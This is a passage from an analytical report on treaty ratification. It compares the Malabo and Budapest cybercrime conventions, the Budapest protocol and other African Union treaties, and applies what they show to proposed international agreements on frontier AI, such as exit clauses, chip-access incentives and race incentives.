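Neither the Malabo Convention nor the Budapest Convention sets a penalty for a party that fails to meet its obligations. Article 32 of Malabo provides for a monitoring mechanism that advises governments and reports regularly to the African Union's Executive Council on each party's progress. Under Article 34, parties that disagree about the treaty must negotiate and then try mediation, conciliation or another peaceful method. A party that never creates a data protection authority might be criticized in a report to ministers, some of whose governments have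 not joined the treaty.

Budapest's rules on disputes are not much stronger, since both sides must agree before a dispute goes to arbitration or court. The practical difference is its oversight committee, which reviews the parties on a few articles at a time, asks how their laws and procedures work, and publishes its assessments with recommendations. The officials who take part come from the same governments that a party will later ask for evidence, so the party has some reason to care about a poor assessment.

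Even so, a state doesn't lose its membership over a poor result, and the European parties that lack some of the required investigative powers are all still in the convention.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides a general remedy for serious breaches. If all the other parties agree, they can suspend or end the treaty with the offender, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. This remedy is of little use for much of Malabo, because a government that neglects data protection mainly harms its own residents and other parties have little reason to act. Under Budapest, a government that ignores requests for evidence obstructs investigations in other countries. Police in those countries can informally give its requests low priority in return, and this reciprocity probably does more to enforce Budapest than any article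 in it.

Fear of punishment therefore can't explain why most African states haven't joined the Malabo Convention. The opposite prediction, that a treaty without enforcement isn't worth joining, fits better, and the Budapest Convention's larger membership is consistent with it. But the two treaties differ in many other ways, including what members receive, and few governments have cited weak enforcement as their reason for staying out. Some may never have thought about joining, because a treaty that demands little attention from its members is easy for other states to ignore.

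### The Second Additional Protocol

The optional Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention offers a cleaner test of how more demanding obligations affect ratification than a comparison of two separate treaties. Only parties to the convention can join the protocol, so every government that considers it has already accepted the convention's less demanding obligations.

The protocol lets police ask an internet company in another country for a subscriber's details, or a domain registrar there who registered a website, without the usual request to that country's government. It also provides for faster exchanges between governments, quick help in emergencies and joint investigations, all subject to human rights and data protection safeguards. Governments therefore give up some control over which foreign requests reach companies on their territory, the kind of control that Russia and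 India wanted to keep.

The protocol opened on 12 May 2022 with 22 signatures and had 52 by November 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*. It needs five ratifications to enter into force. By the end of 2025 only Serbia (February 2023) and Japan (August 2023) had ratified it, according to the list in eucrim's *Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime*. Hungary followed in February 2026 and Costa Rica in April, and the total was still four in November 2026.

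The protocol has gone four and a half years without a fifth ratification, which is much slower than Budapest itself and close to the pace of Malabo. Of the 43 states that had signed by mid-November 2023, three (7%) ratified within three years, compared with 29% for Malabo. Weak administrations can't be the main reason for the delay, because the signatories include Germany, France, Japan, Britain and the United States.

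The protocol's demanding obligations are one explanation for its low ratification. Another is that the signatories want to join but are still changing their laws. *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*, published by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports that 30 to 40 countries have been reforming their legislation in line with the protocol. Governments are also spending money on preparation. In autumn 2026, 150 Italian judges and prosecutors attended training that covered the protocol, although Italy had not ratified it. Governments also have to settle details when they ratify. Costa Rica, for example, designated its public prosecution service to give certain authorisations under the protocol, according to the Dutch government's treaty database.

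Many signatories also had a competing task. Twenty-two of the 52 are members of the European Union, which has written its own rules for obtaining electronic evidence from companies across borders. Their justice ministries had to prepare for both the EU rules and the protocol, and only Hungary among them has ratified the protocol.

The work does not always take this long. Serbia ratified 9 months after signing and Japan after 15, while Hungary took 31 months and Costa Rica 46. Serbia and Japan may have had less to change or given the protocol a higher priority, but the signature lists don't record the reasons.

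Demanding obligations and slow legislation are also partly the same explanation, because stricter treaties usually require more new law. If signatories are willing to ratify but are still changing their laws, a cluster of ratifications should follow over the next two or three years as they finish those reforms. If governments signed to show support but are uneasy about the obligations, many will still not have ratified by 2030. The reported reforms make the first outcome somewhat more likely, at least for the European states.

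The convention's first protocol, on racist and xenophobic material, suggests that the second could end up with only a modest number of parties. The first protocol opened in 2003 and had 38 parties in June 2026, fewer than half of the convention's 82, according to the Council of Europe. By then, 30 parties to the convention had not even signed the second protocol.

A shortage of partners may add to the delay. Many of the largest internet companies are American, so direct requests to companies will be much more useful once the United States ratifies. Until then, another government that ratified would take on the duties for fairly little benefit.

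### Shallow and deep AI agreements

Numerical targets deterred states in the environmental study, and the AI Framework Convention sets none. Its flexible duties are close to the arrangement in Gilligan's model, where states can join at different levels.

How much the convention requires a state to change depends on the country. The European Union's AI Act already regulates many of the same risks, so EU members would have relatively little to change. A country with no AI law and no independent regulator would have to create both. The states that have to change least are likely to join first, and if they do, a good compliance record in the early years would show only that states comply when little is required of them.

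The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues to halt superintelligence is at the other extreme, with a precise numerical limit, continuous inspection and the possibility of military force. The environmental study suggests that the numerical limit would reduce membership. Its finding that enforcement doesn't reduce membership can't be applied here, because none of the treaties it covered is likely to have had penalties remotely like these. The weapons treaties are a better guide, and states that own the banned weapons are prominent among those that stay out of them.

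Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that AI developers, unlike armies, can move to countries with looser rules. They note that Meta withheld a model from the European Union and that dozens of firms asked Brussels in 2025 to delay the AI Act. Neither is quite the same as moving abroad, and a company that needs a very large data centre may find it hard to leave quickly. Still, a government that expects to lose companies to countries outside an AI agreement has a reason not to join that hardly arises in arms control.

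Barrett's model also needs adjusting before it applies to an agreement on frontier AI. It treats all countries as equal, but only a few can train the most capable systems. A stable group of four countries would be a failure for climate policy but might cover most frontier AI development. The model also assumes that each extra country adds the same benefit. If a single country outside the agreement could build a dangerous system, the others' efforts might achieve very little.

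That could make cooperation easier or harder. If each capable state believes that its own departure would wreck the agreement and endanger everyone, it has nothing to gain from leaving or free-riding. If a state instead believes that it could build superintelligence safely and before anyone else, leaving could look like its best choice. The benefit of staying therefore depends heavily on how dangerous each government thinks the technology is, and governments could disagree about that far more than about what a tariff costs.

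### The right to leave

An exit clause makes a demanding treaty less risky to join. A government doesn't have to be confident that the rules will suit it for as long as the treaty lasts, because it can leave after a notice period if they don't. Bernauer and colleagues cite several earlier studies which found that more countries ratify treaties with escape clauses and other flexible terms.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies this to an imagined agreement in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Finke argues that governments would probably want a way out, because their views of the risks and benefits of AI could change faster than their views in other fields. A state with no way out would also be more likely to break the agreement.

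Finke recommends that the agreement run for five years. In that time, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it. A party could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice.

Four months' notice of withdrawal is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed. The treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve months. The Paris Agreement on climate change allowed no withdrawals in its first three years and requires a year's notice after that. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, required three months. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country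 outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to compete, members could be free of the cap by the time that country had built a data centre to use them.

The same clause makes the agreement less valuable to everyone else, since each member can count on the others' restraint for only the next four months. Governments have used withdrawal clauses in arms control treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The withdrawing state decides for itself whether that has happened.

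If the cap has a fixed term, developers who expect it to expire could spend the last year building data centres and lobbying against renewal. Finke recognises this problem and suggests that the limits might have to cover such preparations, which would make them harder to enforce and probably more demanding.

Even without the exit clause, the Vienna Convention would let a party withdraw if all parties consented, if the negotiators had meant to allow it, or if the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. A party could also claim a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a non-member's approach to frontier AI might qualify. Finke would drop the clause only if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

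*Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* identifies three purposes of enforcement in climate policy: to get states to ratify deep commitments, to keep them in, and to make them comply. Governments that want to keep a frontier AI agreement together need enforcement for the same purposes. An exit clause makes states more willing to ratify but also makes it easier for them to leave. Yet the right to leave can keep members in. In Barrett's example, the fourth state stays because the other three would stop cooperating if it left. A member of an AI agreement might likewise stay because its rivals would resume training if it left, provided they found out in time. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, so a Chinese withdrawal with four months' notice would leave the United States time to react, while a secret violation might not.

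## What members get in return

When countries outside a treaty enjoy its benefits too, as in Barrett's model, they can do better by staying out. Members of a trade agreement can withhold its benefits from outsiders, and economists call such a benefit a club good. Outsiders then have more to gain by joining as membership grows.

Club goods also make rules easier to enforce. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gives the example of the 2002 US tariffs on steel. The World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them, and the European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, less than a year before a presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The United States never considered leaving the WTO, because other countries could then have denied it their lower trade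 barriers.

Negotiators can add a club good to a treaty whose main benefit reaches everyone. The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer for all countries, but it bans trade with non-parties in the chemicals it controls and in products containing them. Rich countries also finance a fund under the treaty that pays developing countries' compliance costs. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. According to Barrett, the parties never had to impose the trade ban, because the threat was enough.

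*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* tests whether this design matters by comparing emissions in participating countries with a weighted average of emissions elsewhere. It finds no clear effect for the Kyoto Protocol or the Paris Agreement, under which a country that cheats risks little except the failure of the treaty. The Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol's rules to another group of industrial gases, had similar participation to Paris and sharply reduced members' emissions of those gases. The paper attributes the difference to the design, but cost could explain part of it, since replacing a refrigerant is much easier than replacing coal and oil.

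### When joining starts to pay

Suppose a country that joins a treaty gains 0.5 units of benefit for each existing member, but loses 20 units to new laws, staff and reduced freedom of action.

| Existing members | Benefit to a newcomer | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | −15 |
| 30 | 15 | −5 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 41 | 20.5 | 0.5 |
| 80 | 40 | 20 |

A country benefits on balance from joining only once the treaty has more than 40 members. If joining were equally burdensome for every country, none would want to go first, and the treaty could remain without members even though every country would be better off if all of them joined.

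In practice, joining is less of a burden for some countries. One whose laws already comply might face a burden of only 2, so it would join once there were more than four members. If 45 countries were in this position and the first few joined for other reasons, membership would pass 40 and everyone else would follow. If only 35 were, membership would stop at 35, six short of the number that would make joining worthwhile for the rest. Membership can therefore grow slowly and then speed up, or stop just before it would have sped up.

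Some members are also worth more than others, so a large member can bring the tipping point much closer. If the United States alone were worth 15 to a police force that needs data from American companies, the newcomer would need only 11 other partners.

The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* describes how pressure to join the Montreal Protocol and the rules on oil tankers grew as more countries took part. A shipowner could ignore a certificate that only a few ports required, but not one that most ports required.

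The Budapest Convention only partly fits the pattern. Its total membership has grown steadily, with no sudden increase after the fortieth party joined. But the number of states joining from outside the Council of Europe rose from about 1.4 a year in 2011–2015 to 2.2 in 2016–2021 and 3.6 since then, as one would expect if a larger membership made the convention more useful to them.

Other causes could produce the same curve. Online crime grew over those years, more evidence ended up on foreign servers, and more countries passed laws that made joining easier. The fortieth party has no special significance, since the values of 0.5 and 20 are invented. Better evidence would be that countries tend to join soon after the partners whose evidence they most often need, but the totals can't show this.

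### What Budapest offers its parties

Some benefits of the Budapest Convention are only for parties, while others are also available to states that have only applied to join. The table is based on the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026).

| Benefit | Parties | States that have signed or been invited | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text as a model for national law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
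| Training and help with legislation | Yes, often with priority | Yes, often with priority | Some |
| Place on the oversight committee | Member | Observer | No |
| The treaty as a legal basis for requesting electronic evidence | Yes | No | No |
| Contact points for urgent requests | Yes | No | No |
| Right to join the Second Additional Protocol | Yes | No | No |

The legal basis for requests is probably the most valuable of these. It covers electronic evidence of any crime, so police investigating a murder can use it to ask for messages stored abroad. A state outside the convention can ask for help only under another treaty or as a courtesy.

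The Council of Europe also says there are indications that companies cooperate more readily with authorities in countries that have joined the treaty, because those countries must have suitable laws and safeguards. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in recruiting members. The right to join the Second Additional Protocol has little practical value yet, because the protocol is not in force.

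Training is a limited reward for membership because states can get some of it before they join. The Council of Europe's cybercrime office has helped more than 50 countries bring their laws into line with the convention, many of them before they were invited to join. A state that asks to join can get priority for this help. Parties and observers can also use an international network of trainers and a programme of exchanges between specialists from over 30 countries. Mozambique, which has been invited to join but is not a party, received help developing a data protection law.

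Giving the training early makes sense if its purpose is to help countries qualify for the convention, but it also means a government could accept the training and then lose interest. Few seem to do so, given how many invited states have joined, but the prospect of training can't explain why those states joined. The members-only benefits could explain it, at least for countries with many cross-border investigations. A small state that sends a handful of requests a year has less reason to hurry.

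### What Malabo offers its parties

The advantage that parties to the Malabo Convention have over non-members is much less clear. Article 28 calls on parties without mutual legal assistance agreements to encourage the signing of such agreements, but the convention does not itself give police a comparable legal basis for requesting evidence. A government that ratifies Malabo may therefore have to negotiate a second treaty to get the help it wanted, and it could have negotiated that treaty without ratifying Malabo.

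The data protection rules also offer parties few exclusive benefits. Article 14 restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the African Union (AU) unless they protect it adequately. The restriction depends on AU membership, not ratification, so it does not stop a bank in a Malabo Convention party from sending customer data to an AU member that never ratified the convention.

A government can also use Malabo as a model for its own law without joining. Ratification might reassure investors or help a reforming ministry argue for funds, but a good national law would have much of the same effect. The remaining benefit is that other parties promise to pass similar laws, which helps everyone who deals with those countries, whether or not their own country has joined.

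Wang's *Global (re-)framing of cybercrime* compares the regional cybercrime treaties and concludes that only Budapest has the institutional capacity to shape how states define cybercrime. The paper doesn't study why governments join, but its conclusion is consistent with the difference between the Budapest and Malabo conventions. In terms of the example above, each extra Malabo member may add very little to what a newcomer gains by joining. If so, the treaty has no tipping point, which would explain why states did not join faster once it entered into force.

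### Budapest and denial-of-service attacks

Members might also face a lower risk of attack. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation*, studied distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a computer with traffic from many machines until it stops working. Their data cover a sample of attacks in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. The attackers had forged the addresses the traffic seemed to come from.

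Hui and colleagues compared countries that enforced the Budapest Convention with those that did not, and collected data on national cybercrime laws. According to their appendix, 23 of the 106 countries ratified the convention, 46 passed laws against cybercrime without ratifying it, and 37 did neither.

Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. According to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2017), the reduction was up to 68.7% in countries that enforced the convention without reservations, and enforcement could have meant 96 fewer victims per country per day. There was no similar effect in countries that made a reservation about international cooperation, such as preserving stored data for foreign police. This suggests that attackers cared about international cooperation as well as domestic law.

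The appendix also reproduces posts from a hacker forum. Some users thought foreign police could do nothing to them, and one suggested hiding behind a computer in a country that would not cooperate with investigators. The posts make it more believable that attackers think about borders, though most were written after the study period.

Some attacks seem to have moved to countries that did not enforce the convention, where the number of victims rose. If the researchers did not fully separate this rise from the fall in members' own attacks, the 11.8% would overstate that fall. Suppose two countries each suffer 100 attacks, and five move from the member to the non-member. The gap between them is then ten, although the member's attacks fell by only five and the total did not change.

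The study has other limits. A government that ratifies may be getting tougher on cybercrime in other ways, which would make the convention look more effective than it is. Twelve of the 23 countries had made reservations, so the figure of 68.7% rests on about eleven. The data cover one type of attack and end in 2008, when few countries outside Europe had joined. *Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), an earlier study of 62 countries, also found that joining the convention reduced attacks originating in a country, by about 16% to 25%. Wang and Kim worked on both studies, so the earlier one is not independent confirmation.

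Displacement, if it is real, gives outsiders another reason to join. Suppose, in the earlier example, that each member also pushes 0.1 worth of crime onto every country outside. Joining would then become worthwhile at 34 members instead of 41, because staying out would get worse as the treaty grew. But the 2017 study can't have influenced governments that joined before it appeared, and they may not have noticed the effect themselves.

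### Why African governments hurried over trade

The African Continental Free Trade Area offered the clearest members-only benefit of any recent African Union treaty. A country that ratifies can claim lower tariffs in the other parties' markets. For example, according to an interview in fDi Intelligence, a new rule allowed goods made in Africa's special economic zones, where companies often get tax breaks, to enter the general market of the 47 countries that had ratified. The UN Economic Commission for Africa predicted that the agreement would increase trade within Africa by 15% to 25%, or $50 billion to $70 billion, by 2040, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa's prosperity depends on free trade and mobility*.

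It also had unusual political support. At a Chatham House event, Wamkele Mene, who heads the free trade area's secretariat, called it a "flagship project" of the African Union and a tool for economic development. Presidents could present it as a historic achievement more easily than they could a treaty on data protection authorities.

But governments ratified the agreement so quickly in part because it did not yet require much. Taye (2019), in *Creating the Political Will for Realizing the Gains of the AfCFTA*, points out that the agreement entered into force before negotiators had settled the tariff cuts or the rules of origin, which determine how much of a product must come from the member countries. Governments had broadly agreed to liberalise 90% of trade but didn't yet know which of their industries would face new competition. WTO members, by contrast, finished their negotiations before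 they signed. Taye saw the rush as a sign of "empty enthusiasm" that might not last.

The agreement's later protocols support Taye's explanation. Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the organisation was counting on Ghana and Kenya to help secure the first ratifications of its second-phase protocols, and that other members were slow to follow. If trade treaties were always ratified quickly, these protocols should have been too. The original agreement combined a large potential reward with obligations that were still vague.

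Two other African Union treaties from about the same time help to separate those causes.

| Treaty | Adopted | Ratifications | What parties stand to gain | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade area | March 2018 | 24 by June 2019, 48 by March 2025 | Lower tariffs in other parties' markets | Protection for some industries, undecided at first |
| Medicines agency | February 2019 | 34 by October 2026 | Simpler routes to approval in several countries | Some separate national procedures |
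| Free movement of people | January 2018 | 4 by July 2025 | Easier travel, residence and business abroad | Some control of borders, and visa fees |

The free trade total for 2025 comes from Bantu Gazette's *AfCFTA Marks 7 Years Since Launch* (2025).

The African Medicines Agency aims to help companies get medicines and vaccines approved in several countries. Delese Mimi Darko, who leads the agency, wrote in The New Times' *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (2026) that it would not replace national regulators or remove sovereignty. Governments therefore give up fairly little control by joining, which may be why the treaty has attracted so many of them. But the benefits are slower and less certain than those of a tariff cut, since the agency began work only in October 2025.

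Health Policy Watch's *Thirty-nine of the AU's 55 Member States Are Now Aligned* predicts "snow-balling benefits" as more countries join the African Medicines Agency, but ratification has not sped up yet. In October 2026, Nigeria became the 34th state to ratify, according to Obinna (2026), in *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*. That made three new ratifications in about eight months, roughly the same rate as over the previous seven years.

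The free movement protocol is a harder case for the theory, because it also promises benefits that parties can withhold from non-parties. Thirty-two states signed it, but it has only four of the 15 ratifications it needs: Mali, Niger, Rwanda, and São Tomé and Príncipe. No state has ratified it since 2019, according to Brookings' *The whys and hows of the mobility of Africans in Africa*. In DW's *Why Don't All Africans Have Free Movement Within Africa?*, African Union officials and others say governments worry most about security, along with incompatible border systems and lost visa fees. The Institute for Security Studies says middle-income countries also fear mass migration from poorer ones.

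For such a government, a larger membership is not clearly better. If each new party adds 0.5 units of benefit from trade and tourism but 0.6 units of feared harm, the protocol becomes less attractive as more states join. Some governments also fear that the protocol would take full effect once 15 states ratify it, but only the first of its three phases would begin then, as The Conversation's *Free movement of people across Africa* explains. Many Africans already travel without visas within regional groups such as the East African Community, so the protocol would add less for them than its text suggests.

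Members-only benefits therefore help explain why governments ratify, but only when weighed against the burdens of joining. The free trade agreement offered large benefits and imposed light burdens at first, while the medicines agency offered smaller benefits and imposed modest burdens. Free movement seemed too burdensome to most governments despite its benefits. Three treaties are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that Malabo's main weakness is that it requires new laws and institutions while giving parties so little in return.

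### Rewards for joining an AI agreement

The AI Framework Convention has much the same weakness. Its parties get a seat in the conference that oversees it, but no fund, computing power or access to AI models. It even encourages parties to help non-parties follow its terms. That makes sense as a way to spread good rules, but it leaves governments few practical reasons to join. A government may still ratify to show its commitment to human rights or to influence how the treaty develops.

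Several proposals would offer members more. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check how countries regulate the most capable AI systems. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed the agency's checks or did not join could not import the latest AI chips.

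The chips would be a strong club good because so few countries can supply them. Belfield names the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and notes that many steps in production depend on a single company. An agreement among those five would have chips to offer from the first day. In the earlier example, this would be like the first five members together being worth more than 20, so no one would have to wait for a large membership.

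Belfield acknowledges several objections. A ban would encourage smuggling and lead excluded countries to develop their own chips, though he expects chip development to take years if not decades. Countries, especially large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, could resent the division between those that control the technology and those that must qualify for it. China might see the agreement as hostile, but Belfield replies that it would at least give China a way to regain access, which American export controls do not.

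The first stage would need only a register of chips, which could start with reports from six companies. Later stages are less certain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals of this kind depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules. Until those tools are reliable enough, members could control who buys chips more easily than what buyers do with them.

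The right to buy chips would also be worth little to a country without the electricity or data centres to use them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) considers other rewards, including access to AI models and a share of the profits or tax revenue from AI. Governments could offer these only to countries that follow safety rules. Money is easy to restrict to members and useful to almost any country, but a government deciding whether to join would have to trust that the payments would continue.

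Access to models is harder to reserve for members. Dennis and colleagues note that people in most countries can already use the main chatbots, and that anyone can download a model whose developer has published it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) says that markets have already spread some consumer AI widely, though many countries lack the infrastructure to benefit fully. Members could still offer early or cheaper access to systems that companies have not released to the public, but the owners may be less willing to share the more dangerous ones.

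Safety research is also an awkward reward for joining a treaty, because withholding the results from outsiders might put members themselves at risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for a joint laboratory whose work could attract states to a treaty. If the laboratory found a way to prevent a disaster that could spread across borders, members would want every developer to use it, including those outside the treaty. Members could still reserve jobs, training and a say in the research for themselves.

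Members could also close their markets to AI services from countries outside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators meant to ban trade in goods made using the controlled chemicals, even if the goods no longer contained any, but experts found that this was not feasible. Likewise, a ban on nonmembers' chatbots would be easier to apply than one on cars or medicines designed with the help of nonmembers' AI.

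All these rewards attract members only if outsiders have no easier way to get the same things. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) describes a proposed Chinese initiative that aims for wide membership and emphasises development and respect for sovereignty. If WAICO or its members supplied computing power without strict safety conditions, a country refused chips by another group could turn to them instead. Dennis and colleagues also warn that powerful states could use benefits to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. A government that suspects this might prefer a less generous supplier.

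The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the usual model for such bargains. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how countries that gave up the option of nuclear weapons got access to peaceful nuclear technology under IAEA safeguards, along with a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. An AI agreement could make a similar offer to countries that want AI but are not trying to lead in it.

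It would do less for the leading countries, which already have the chips and models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers when a country ahead in an AI race would sign. As an invented example, suppose an equal agreement is worth 1 to the leader, winning the race is worth 2, and losing or causing a catastrophe is worth 0. With an 80% chance of winning and a 40% chance that winning ends in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 2, or 0.96, which is less than the agreement, so the leader should sign. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, racing is worth 1.12. The country behind would then have to offer concessions worth more than 0.12, perhaps a larger share of the profits or more votes in the organisation that runs the agreement.

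## Treaty scope, entry rules and competing treaties

A treaty's drafting and its rules for joining can slow ratification even when most governments like its aims. A treaty that covers several subjects needs more ministries to agree, and one that is hard to amend can go out of date before it takes effect. A government that dislikes the terms may also be able to choose a competing treaty. African states can choose among the Malabo, Budapest and UN conventions, and some also have an Arab or a West African agreement.

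### Three subjects in one text

The African Union Commission's *Draft African Union Convention on the Establishment of a Credible Legal Framework* (2011), which became the Malabo Convention, already covered electronic commerce, personal data, cybersecurity and cybercrime. According to Chatham House, full ratification would make Africa the only region with a continental treaty that combines these fields. But African countries have generally passed separate cybersecurity and data protection laws, and Chatham House thinks the combined structure hindered the convention.

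A government can't ratify only the chapter it likes. Suppose three ministries must each approve the part of a treaty that concerns them, and each has an 80% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Ministries that answer to the same president are not really independent, so the true figure would probably be between 51% and 80%.

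A state could use a reservation to deal with a narrow objection, but excluding a whole chapter might well defeat the treaty's object and purpose, which the general rules forbid. Combining subjects can also help a treaty, because a justice ministry that badly wants the cybercrime rules may get the data protection rules ratified too. The African Union never offered the subjects separately, so nobody can measure which effect was larger.

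Some articles of the African Union's treaty are hard to fit into national law. Article 29 requires parties to make it a crime to insult people through a computer because of their race, religion or political opinion, among other grounds. South Africa's constitution protects free expression and makes an exception for advocacy of hatred only if it is based on race, ethnicity, gender or religion and incites harm. A law against insulting people for their political opinions would probably be unconstitutional there.

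Article 31 gives powers to an "investigating judge", an official common in French-style legal systems. In most English-speaking African countries, police investigate and ask a court for a warrant. This difference is a smaller problem, since Ghana and Zambia joined anyway and presumably let their ordinary courts use those powers.

The data protection rules create more work. Under Article 10, an organisation must declare most data processing to the national authority before it starts, and it needs permission to use biometric data or national identity numbers. Article 29 makes it a crime to skip these steps, even through negligence. *Entry into Force of the Malabo Convention* (Diallo, 2024) calls the system cumbersome and favours holding organisations responsible and checking them afterwards. The European Union dropped its general duty to notify regulators in 2018. An African country that copied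 the newer European approach would have to add the older one to comply with Malabo, although its authority could exempt common, low-risk uses of data.

Another supposed conflict is probably a misreading. Article 2(1)(a) requires parties to let people carry on electronic commerce freely, except for gambling, legal representation and the work of notaries. A party may therefore allow online betting but doesn't have to. EU Cyber Direct says that the article seeks to abolish gambling, including betting and lotteries, but on that reading it would also abolish legal representation. A government could keep its national lottery under this article, though an official who had read only a summary might think the lottery had to be abolished.

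The Malabo Convention's coverage of several subjects can explain only part of its slow progress, because the single-subject treaties on a monetary fund and on border cooperation seem to have done worse.

### Twelve years from draft to treaty

Negotiators took about three and a half years to turn the January 2011 draft into an adopted text, and states took nearly nine more to bring it into force. By then, 33 African countries had laws on electronic transactions and personal data and 39 had laws on cybercrime, according to UN figures cited by Diallo. Their officials had to compare these laws with an older text and perhaps amend them to match it. The African Union had also published a separate Data Policy Framework in 2022.

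The convention has no rules on artificial intelligence. ChatGPT appeared about half a year before the treaty took effect, and by 2026 AI was involved in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa, according to Interpol figures in allAfrica. Diallo wants the text updated to cover AI, cyberterrorism and digital markets.

The convention's criminal provisions already cover some newer crimes. Articles 29 and 30 require laws against hindering a computer system, altering data fraudulently and extorting money by means of computer data. These laws would apply to ransomware, in which an attacker locks a victim's files and demands payment, although EU Cyber Direct lists it among the newer activities that the parties should debate criminalising. Using a cloned voice to trick a bank's customer is also still fraud. The rules for companies have wider gaps. For instance, they don't require developers to test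 AI systems for bias.

No party appears to have formally proposed a revision. A Diplo timeline has the entry "Revisionists" for 2023 but does not explain it. Diallo and EU Cyber Direct both want a review, but neither describes one that is under way.

A revision would also be slow. Any party may propose one, and the African Union's assembly of heads of state then votes on it. But Article 37 applies the convention's entry rule to amendments, so 15 states must ratify an amendment before it takes effect. The last official list has 16 parties, so almost all of them would have to ratify. If ratification took as long as it did for the original convention, an amendment adopted in 2027 would take effect in about 2036.

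Diallo suggests that an expert body propose updates at least once a year. That would produce more proposals, but ratification accounts for most of the time an amendment takes, and annual amendments could leave parties bound by different versions of the treaty.

### Thresholds of 5, 15 and 40

The table shows when the Malabo and Budapest conventions reached the numbers of ratifications that the three treaties require.

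| Ratifications | Malabo Convention | Budapest Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (Budapest's threshold) | June 2019, after 5 years | Early 2004, after less than 2½ years |
| 15 (Malabo's threshold) | May 2023, after nearly 9 years | 2006, after about 4½ years |
| 40 (the UN convention's threshold) | Not reached | After 2010, more than 9 years |

If the Budapest Convention had required 40 ratifications, it would have taken longer to enter into force than Malabo did. Malabo requires ratification by a larger share of eligible states than the UN convention does, since 15 is 27% of the African Union's members and 40 is 21% of the UN's.

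A low ratification threshold lets a few willing governments start. Police in the countries that first joined the Budapest Convention could use it from July 2004, so other governments could see how it worked before deciding whether to join. With a high threshold, early members don't have to take on burdensome duties while most of their neighbours do nothing. That protection matters for a treaty that puts members' industries at a disadvantage, but much less for the Malabo Convention, because most of its duties concern what a government does at home.

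A high threshold also gives governments a reason to wait. Qatar ratified the UN convention in February 2026 but can't use it to request evidence until 90 days after the fortieth deposit. A government that expects the fortieth deposit to take years loses little by ratifying later, and if most governments reason this way, it will take even longer.

A lower threshold for entry into force would probably not have brought the Malabo Convention many more members. With the Budapest Convention's threshold, it would have entered into force in July 2019, but states did not join any faster after it did so in 2023. The threshold affects membership mainly if the treaty, once in force, offers members something they could not get before.

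### Invitations that expire

States that need an invitation to join the Budapest Convention must first request one. The Council of Europe then consults the existing parties, and if they all consent, its Committee of Ministers issues the invitation.

Any party can object to a candidate, so each new member adds a potential veto. If each of the 82 parties had a one in a thousand chance of objecting to a candidate, the chance of at least one objection would be about 8%. But the parties seem fairly open, because they have invited Kazakhstan and Malaysia, whose political systems are quite different from most of Europe's. The requirement for a draft law probably delays candidates more than the vote does.

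Burkina Faso's five-year invitation lapsed in December 2024 and Niger's in April 2025, according to the Council of Europe. Soldiers overthrew both countries' governments after the invitations were issued, so the lapses may be due more to the coups than to the treaty. Guatemala's invitation is valid until April 2027 and Timor-Leste's until October 2027.

The deadline may help officials who want their country to join, because they can warn a minister that missing it means applying again. Mexico has held an invitation with no expiry date since 2007 without joining, whereas Kiribati joined a year after its invitation and Papua New Guinea after about a year and a half. Three countries are too few to establish that deadlines work, but a deadline is easy to add. Malabo and the UN convention set no deadline for joining.

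### Arab and West African alternatives

The League of Arab States adopted its own convention on information technology offences in December 2010. It came into force in 2014, after seven ratifications. It covers hacking and computer fraud, and also online terrorist propaganda, which the Budapest Convention leaves out. Ten African Union members belong to the Arab League, including Algeria, Egypt and Morocco.

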